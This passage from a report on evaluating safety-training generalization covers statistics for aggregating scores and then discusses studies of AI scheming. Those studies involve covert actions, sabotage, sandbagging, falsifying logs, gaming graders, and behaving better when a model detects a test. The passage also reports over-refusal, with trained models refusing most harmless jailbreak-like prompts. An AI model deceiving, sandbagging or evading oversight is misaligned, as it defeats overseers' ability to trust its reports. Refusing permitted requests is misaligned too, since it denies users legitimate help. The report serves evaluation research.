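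The pooled score is lower because pooling weights each set by the baseline's failures on it, and 60 of the 65 failures come from the harder set. The pooled score also depends on the sizes of the sets. With 1,000 prompts in the easier set instead of 100, it would be 80/110 = 73%, although neither model has changed.

*CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents that write and run code, pools its results, so scenarios with more samples count for more. *SkillTester* (2026), which tests add-on skills for agents, instead takes the unweighted mean of three pass rates, one each for abnormal behavior, permission boundaries and sensitive data. By default, it labels a skill "Risky" if the mean is below 80. A skill that passes only 40% of the sensitive-data checks but every other check has a mean of exactly 80, so it gets the milder label "Caution".

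Pooling estimates the share of all failures that training prevents, so it suits a developer whose users send roughly the same mix of prompts as the test. Averaging suits a developer who cares equally about each shift, but a single failure can change the average a lot when the baseline rarely fails on one of them. Suppose the running example had a third set of 200 prompts, on which the baseline fails twice and the trained model three times. Headroom closed on that set is −50%, and averaging it with the harder set's 67% gives 8%. If the harder set also has 200 prompts, pooling the two gives 65%.

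Sometimes neither number reflects how a model behaves for the users a developer has in mind. Neuwinger and colleagues also tested released models on harmful requests in English and in translation. Llama-3.3-70B failed on 13.0% of the original English prompts but only 5.3% of the translated ones. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rates were 0% in English and 13.7% in translation. An average over 60 languages gives English a weight of one-sixtieth, which would make Llama look safer than it is in English.

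### When training fails on one shift

An average can also hide a shift on which training had no effect. Researchers can summarize scores with the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean (for four scores, the fourth root of their product) or the worst score alone.

| Headroom closed on four shifts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.675 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
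| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A given improvement raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount on any shift, so success on three shifts can make up for total failure on the fourth. The geometric mean depends on proportional improvement. Doubling any one of the four scores raises it by 19%, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 on the weakest shift has the same effect as going from 0.45 to 0.9 on another. The worst-case score rises only when the weakest shift improves.

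The geometric mean is zero if headroom closed is zero on any benchmark, so it gives the first row the same score as training that did nothing anywhere. It also has no sensible value when headroom closed is negative, so Chen and colleagues set the whole score to zero if any benchmark is at or below its baseline. A small improvement on one noisy benchmark can therefore decide whether a method scores well or gets zero.

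The worst case is the natural choice when an attacker can pick the shift, because an attacker who knows which attack works will not use the others. *INSEP* (2026) proposes a defense that makes a model's refusals harder to strip out, and scores several such defenses on safety and usefulness combined. The main results average the harm across attacks. Counting only the most harmful attack on each model lowered INSEP's score by 7% and that of a rival, LAT, by 58%, so the average overstated how much protection LAT gave. The second-place defense also changed, with INSEP leading one rival by 0.236 on the average and a different one by 0.338 in the worst case.

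But the worst of many measured failure rates partly reflects bad luck. Suppose a model fails on exactly 1% of prompts under each of 26 shifts, and each test has 100 prompts. The worst measured rate would be 3% or more nearly nine times in ten, and adding more tests would push it higher. It is fairer to use one batch of prompts to find the shift where the model fails most and another to measure its failure rate there.

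### Why ratios need intervals

The retained share, R, is unstable when the ID gain is small, and a confidence interval shows how unstable. Suppose ID failures fall from 4% to 1%, with 200 independent prompts in each cell. That is 8 failures before training and 2 after, a gain of 3 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gain would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

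√(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.01 × 0.99/200) = 0.0155, or 1.55 points

The 95% confidence interval for the ID gain is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.05 to 6 points. A gain of zero is just compatible with the data. Since R divides by this gain, R could be arbitrarily large.

The usual way to handle this is Fieller's method, which the statistician Edgar Fieller developed in the 1940s. It avoids dividing. If the true retained share is R, then the held-out gain minus R times the ID gain should be zero, apart from random error. The method tries each possible value of R and keeps those for which the difference is small enough to be chance:

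|G_OOD − R × G_ID| ≤ 1.96 × √(s_OOD² + R² × s_ID²)

Here G is the safety gain on each set and s is its standard error. Suppose held-out failures fall from 10% to 4%, a gain of 6 points with a standard error of 2.53. The estimate of R is 6/3 = 200%. An R of zero fails the test, because 6 is more than 1.96 × 2.53 = 5.0. But every R of 1,000% or more passes. At 1,000%, the difference is 24 points, which is below the limit of 31.

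R is either at least 31% or below about −13,000%. The negative values are possible because the true ID gain might be slightly below zero. The data suggest that some of the gain transferred but put no upper limit on how much.

Franz (2007) illustrates the method geometrically in *Ratios*. The ID gain is on the horizontal axis, the held-out gain is on the vertical axis, and R is the slope of the line from the origin to the result. An ellipse around the result shows its uncertainty. The interval for R contains the slopes of all lines from the origin that pass through the ellipse. If the ellipse touches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical and the interval is unbounded.

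A reliable method for computing a ratio's confidence interval must sometimes give an unbounded one. Franz cites a proof that any method that always gives finite limits can fall short of its stated confidence level by any amount. In one published data set that he reanalyzed, where the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero, the upper limit was 498 with Fieller's method and below 10 with each of the alternatives.

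One alternative is the bootstrap. A computer draws prompts at random from the test results, allowing repeats, to make a new sample of the same size. It calculates R for that sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the values. In the example, about 3% of the new samples would have an ID gain of zero or less, which would make R undefined or very negative.

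Franz's simulations suggest that an ordinary bootstrap is safe if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator. For a gain of 3 points, that means a standard error below 1 point, which takes about 480 prompts per cell. Otherwise, he recommends Fieller's method or a bootstrap that resamples the test statistic instead of the ratio. Another common shortcut, the delta method, approximates the ratio with a straight line. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows in simulations that delta-method intervals can also contain the true value too rarely when the denominator is close to zero.

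More prompts help. With 1,000 in each cell and the same failure rates, the interval for R would run from 111% to 393%.

Pairing the two models' results by prompt also reduces the uncertainty. The calculation above treats the models' prompts as separate samples, but evaluators normally give both models the same prompts. Suppose the baseline also failed the two ID prompts that the trained model failed. Training then fixed six failures and introduced none, and the interval for the ID gain narrows to between 0.6 and 5.4 points. If the held-out failures overlap in the same way, the interval for R becomes bounded but still runs from 75% to 980%. Evaluators can do this calculation only if they keep the result for each prompt, not just the totals.

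### Training models not to scheme

One of the best-known results on how safety training generalizes is an average over 26 evaluations. It comes from a September 2025 study in which researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, tried to train models not to scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe the study, which later papers cite as Schoen and colleagues. Current models rarely have long-term plans of their own, so the researchers measured covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

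The researchers used a method called deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which write out their reasoning before acting. Each model first worked through training tasks with a written list of principles in view, such as "No covert actions or strategic deception". The researchers kept the attempts in which the model behaved well and reasoned about the principles, then trained it to imitate them without seeing the list. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with rewards based on the model's actions, not its reasoning.

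All the training tasks involved one kind of covert action, secretly breaking a rule. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk by one of the researchers, explains that the model could finish these tasks only by breaking the rule, so the right response was to stop and tell someone. The 26 test evaluations covered more than 180 environments and many other kinds of misbehavior, including sabotage, cheating on tests and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Different researchers built the test environments independently so they would differ from the training tasks.

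OpenAI also ran a separate test called Chat Deception, which uses conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic.

| | Before | After | Points removed | Percentage reduction | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 26 evaluations | 13.0% | 0.4% | 12.6 | 97% | 33 |
| o4-mini, 26 evaluations | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.4 | 97% | 29 |
| Chat Deception | 31.4% | 14.2% | 17.2 | 55% | 2.2 |

OpenAI and Apollo Research highlight the fold reduction of about 30, which is again the least precise of the three measures. The published rate of 0.3% for o4-mini is rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.25% to 0.35%, and the true fold reduction from 25 to 35. The percentage reduction could only be between 96% and 97%.

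Chat Deception improved the most in points but by far the least on the other two measures. OpenAI cautions that it measured this test differently, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, a model that deceives in one in seven conversations after training is much less safe than a reader would infer from the 0.4%. OpenAI says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

#### What the average leaves out

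If all 26 evaluations have equal weight, an average of 0.4% could mean that o3 misbehaved 0.4% of the time in each of them. It could also mean that o3 misbehaved 10.4% of the time in one evaluation and never in the other 25, which would make it dangerous in a specific and predictable situation.

The two organizations describe the remaining cases by how the model reasoned. Sometimes it ignored the principles, and sometimes it cited them and then acted covertly anyway. Very rarely, it made up a principle or claimed that an existing one required it to lie. These descriptions help improve the training, but someone deciding where to use the model needs the failure rate for each evaluation.

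The rates also depend on how strictly cases are counted. According to the talk, the researchers read the model's reasoning in every flagged case and counted only those in which it clearly intended to deceive. A looser count would roughly double all the numbers. If the rates before and after training both doubled, the reduction in percentage points would double too, but the percentage and fold reductions would stay the same. The strict count could still favor the trained model if training made it less likely to state its intentions, because some covert actions would then go uncounted.

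The published results are not enough to calculate R. The talk reports a failure rate of zero or almost zero for the trained models on the training tasks, but it doesn't give the rate before training. If o3 had acted covertly on 50% of those tasks before training, R would be 12.6/50, or about 25%. If it had done so on 13%, the same rate as on the held-out evaluations, R would be about 97%.

Headroom closed requires less information here, because if the failure rate falls to zero, training has closed 100% of the headroom whatever the baseline was. The headroom ratio for both models is therefore about 97%, which indicates excellent transfer within the test setting. But the near-zero failure rate seems to come from the training tasks themselves, not from new tasks of the same kind, so it may be slightly too low. If so, the true ratio is a little higher.

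Most of the improvement remained after o4-mini received a large amount of additional training on skills such as coding. Its covert action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The percentage reduction fell only from 97% to 91%, while the fold reduction fell from 29 to 11.

#### Models that know they are being tested

Training might also have taught the models to recognize tests and behave well in them. Apollo Research reports that the share of samples in which a model's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested for alignment or honesty rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

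Awareness of being tested changes o3's behavior. According to the talk, when the researchers removed passages in which o3 had written that it was being tested and let it continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

Stated awareness of being tested cannot explain most of o3's improvement. The share of o3 samples that state this awareness rose by 2.2 points, while the rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if every additional aware sample would otherwise have been a covert action, awareness would explain only 17% of the drop. For o4-mini, the upper limit is 4.6 of 8.4 points, or 55%. The true shares are probably much smaller, since removing awareness changed o3's behavior in only about one case in nine. These limits do not account for cases where a model recognizes a test without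 writing it down.

The shift that matters most is from tests to real use, and none of the metrics in this report's tables measure it, because all the held-out evaluations are still tests. A model that has learned to behave well whenever it suspects a test can generalize perfectly across all 26 evaluations and still behave differently with real users. This could explain the smaller improvement on Chat Deception, although the different method of measurement could also be responsible.

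Follow-up work made the problem look more serious. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) examines reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. This reasoning became more common while o3 was learning general skills, before any safety training. The paper compares o3 late in its general skills training with the released model, which had also been through ordinary alignment training.

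| Evaluation | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Sandbagging without an assigned goal | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

An average of the two evaluations would show misaligned actions falling from 48% to 6% and hide that sandbagging became six times as common. Even the good result is ambiguous. OpenAI says the model may have learned either to keep honest logs for the right reasons or not to write down its thoughts about oversight, and the researchers cannot yet tell which.

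In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

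A late version of o3 from before any safety training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The wider gap in the later version suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to what it thought would be rewarded.

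These versions had no anti-scheming training, so the result does not show that the trained o3 behaves this way. But Højmark and colleagues note that the anti-scheming training in the 2025 study generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. A model like this could do well on any test whose purpose it can guess.

Evaluators have no settled way to adjust for test awareness. In the talk, the speaker said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 54% to 80% of samples, depending on how strictly the researchers counted, and that he could no longer trust its scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such statements in 16% of samples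 from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate may mean that the newer model is less aware of tests, or just that it is less likely to mention them.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request shows perfect transfer on the headroom ratio. The anti-scheming researchers anticipated this problem in training and added tasks that looked almost the same as the others but had an honest solution, so a model that always refused would lose reward.

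*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) trained two versions of a model to respond with refusals. Both had an attack success rate of 0% on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, as the researchers had predicted. But a test on 200 ordinary instructions showed that neither model was refusing selectively.

The harmless prompts must come from the same shift as the harmful ones. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) show why in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B thousands of jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and sampled 64 responses to each. They kept the prompts that produced both harmful and safe responses, and trained the model to answer each with one of its own safe responses. They trained some versions on only the hardest half of these prompts. They trained others on harmless prompts as well, written like jailbreaks, such as long role-playing scenarios with an innocent request.

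The researchers tested each version on new WildJailbreak prompts, as the in-distribution (ID) test, and on WildGuardMix, a separate collection. Both also include harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

| Training | Failures, ID | Failures, held-out | Headroom ratio | Harmless prompts refused, ID | Harmless prompts refused, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 6.5% | | 14.3% | 21.8% |
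| Hardest jailbreaks | 1.1% | 0.0% | 106% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| Hardest jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 3.4% | 1.8% | 87% | 66.2% | 72.5% |
| Random jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 6.8% | 3.8% | 63% | 52.4% | 54.5% |

The version with the best transfer score refuses 94.1% of harmless prompts in the held-out set, and the version with the worst score refuses the fewest. Training on the hardest jailbreaks raised refusals of harmless prompts by 75.7 points on the in-distribution test and 72.3 points on the held-out set, so the over-refusal transferred almost completely. Gupta and colleagues write that the model had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

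Testing only on plain harmless prompts would have made over-refusal look much smaller. The version trained on the hardest jailbreaks and harmless prompts refuses 19.0% of plain harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, but 72.5% of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The jailbreak training seems to be the cause, because a comparison model trained only on plain harmless prompts refuses just 28.1% of the lookalikes.

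Gupta and colleagues argue for comparing versions on both error rates at once. The mixed training leads to far fewer refusals of harmless requests but more harmful responses, so it is not strictly better, although they describe it that way. The choice depends on how common and how serious each error is. Suppose 1,000 prompts in the style of WildGuardMix include 100 harmful ones. Compared with the untrained model, the version trained on the hardest jailbreaks would give 6 or 7 fewer harmful responses and refuse about 650 more harmless requests. That might be worthwhile if the harmful requests were about biological weapons, but not if they were about insults.

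Neuwinger and colleagues make the comparison even closer by building harmless twins of their harmful prompts. They replace the words that make a request harmful and keep the rest of the sentence. Their training prompts came from WildGuardMix, so new prompts from that source can serve as the ID test, with HarmBench as the held-out shift. These are the results after imitation training followed by DPO, averaged over many languages:

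| Model | Headroom closed, ID | Headroom closed, held-out | Harmless twins refused, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 95% | 86% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 87% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 95% | 87% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

The three models' results are nearly identical on the harmful prompts but differ on the harmless twins. On the twins, Apertus became more helpful, Llama barely changed, and Olmo went from refusing about one request in 37 to one in five. The doubtful labels in this data set cannot explain that difference, because all three models were tested on the same twins.
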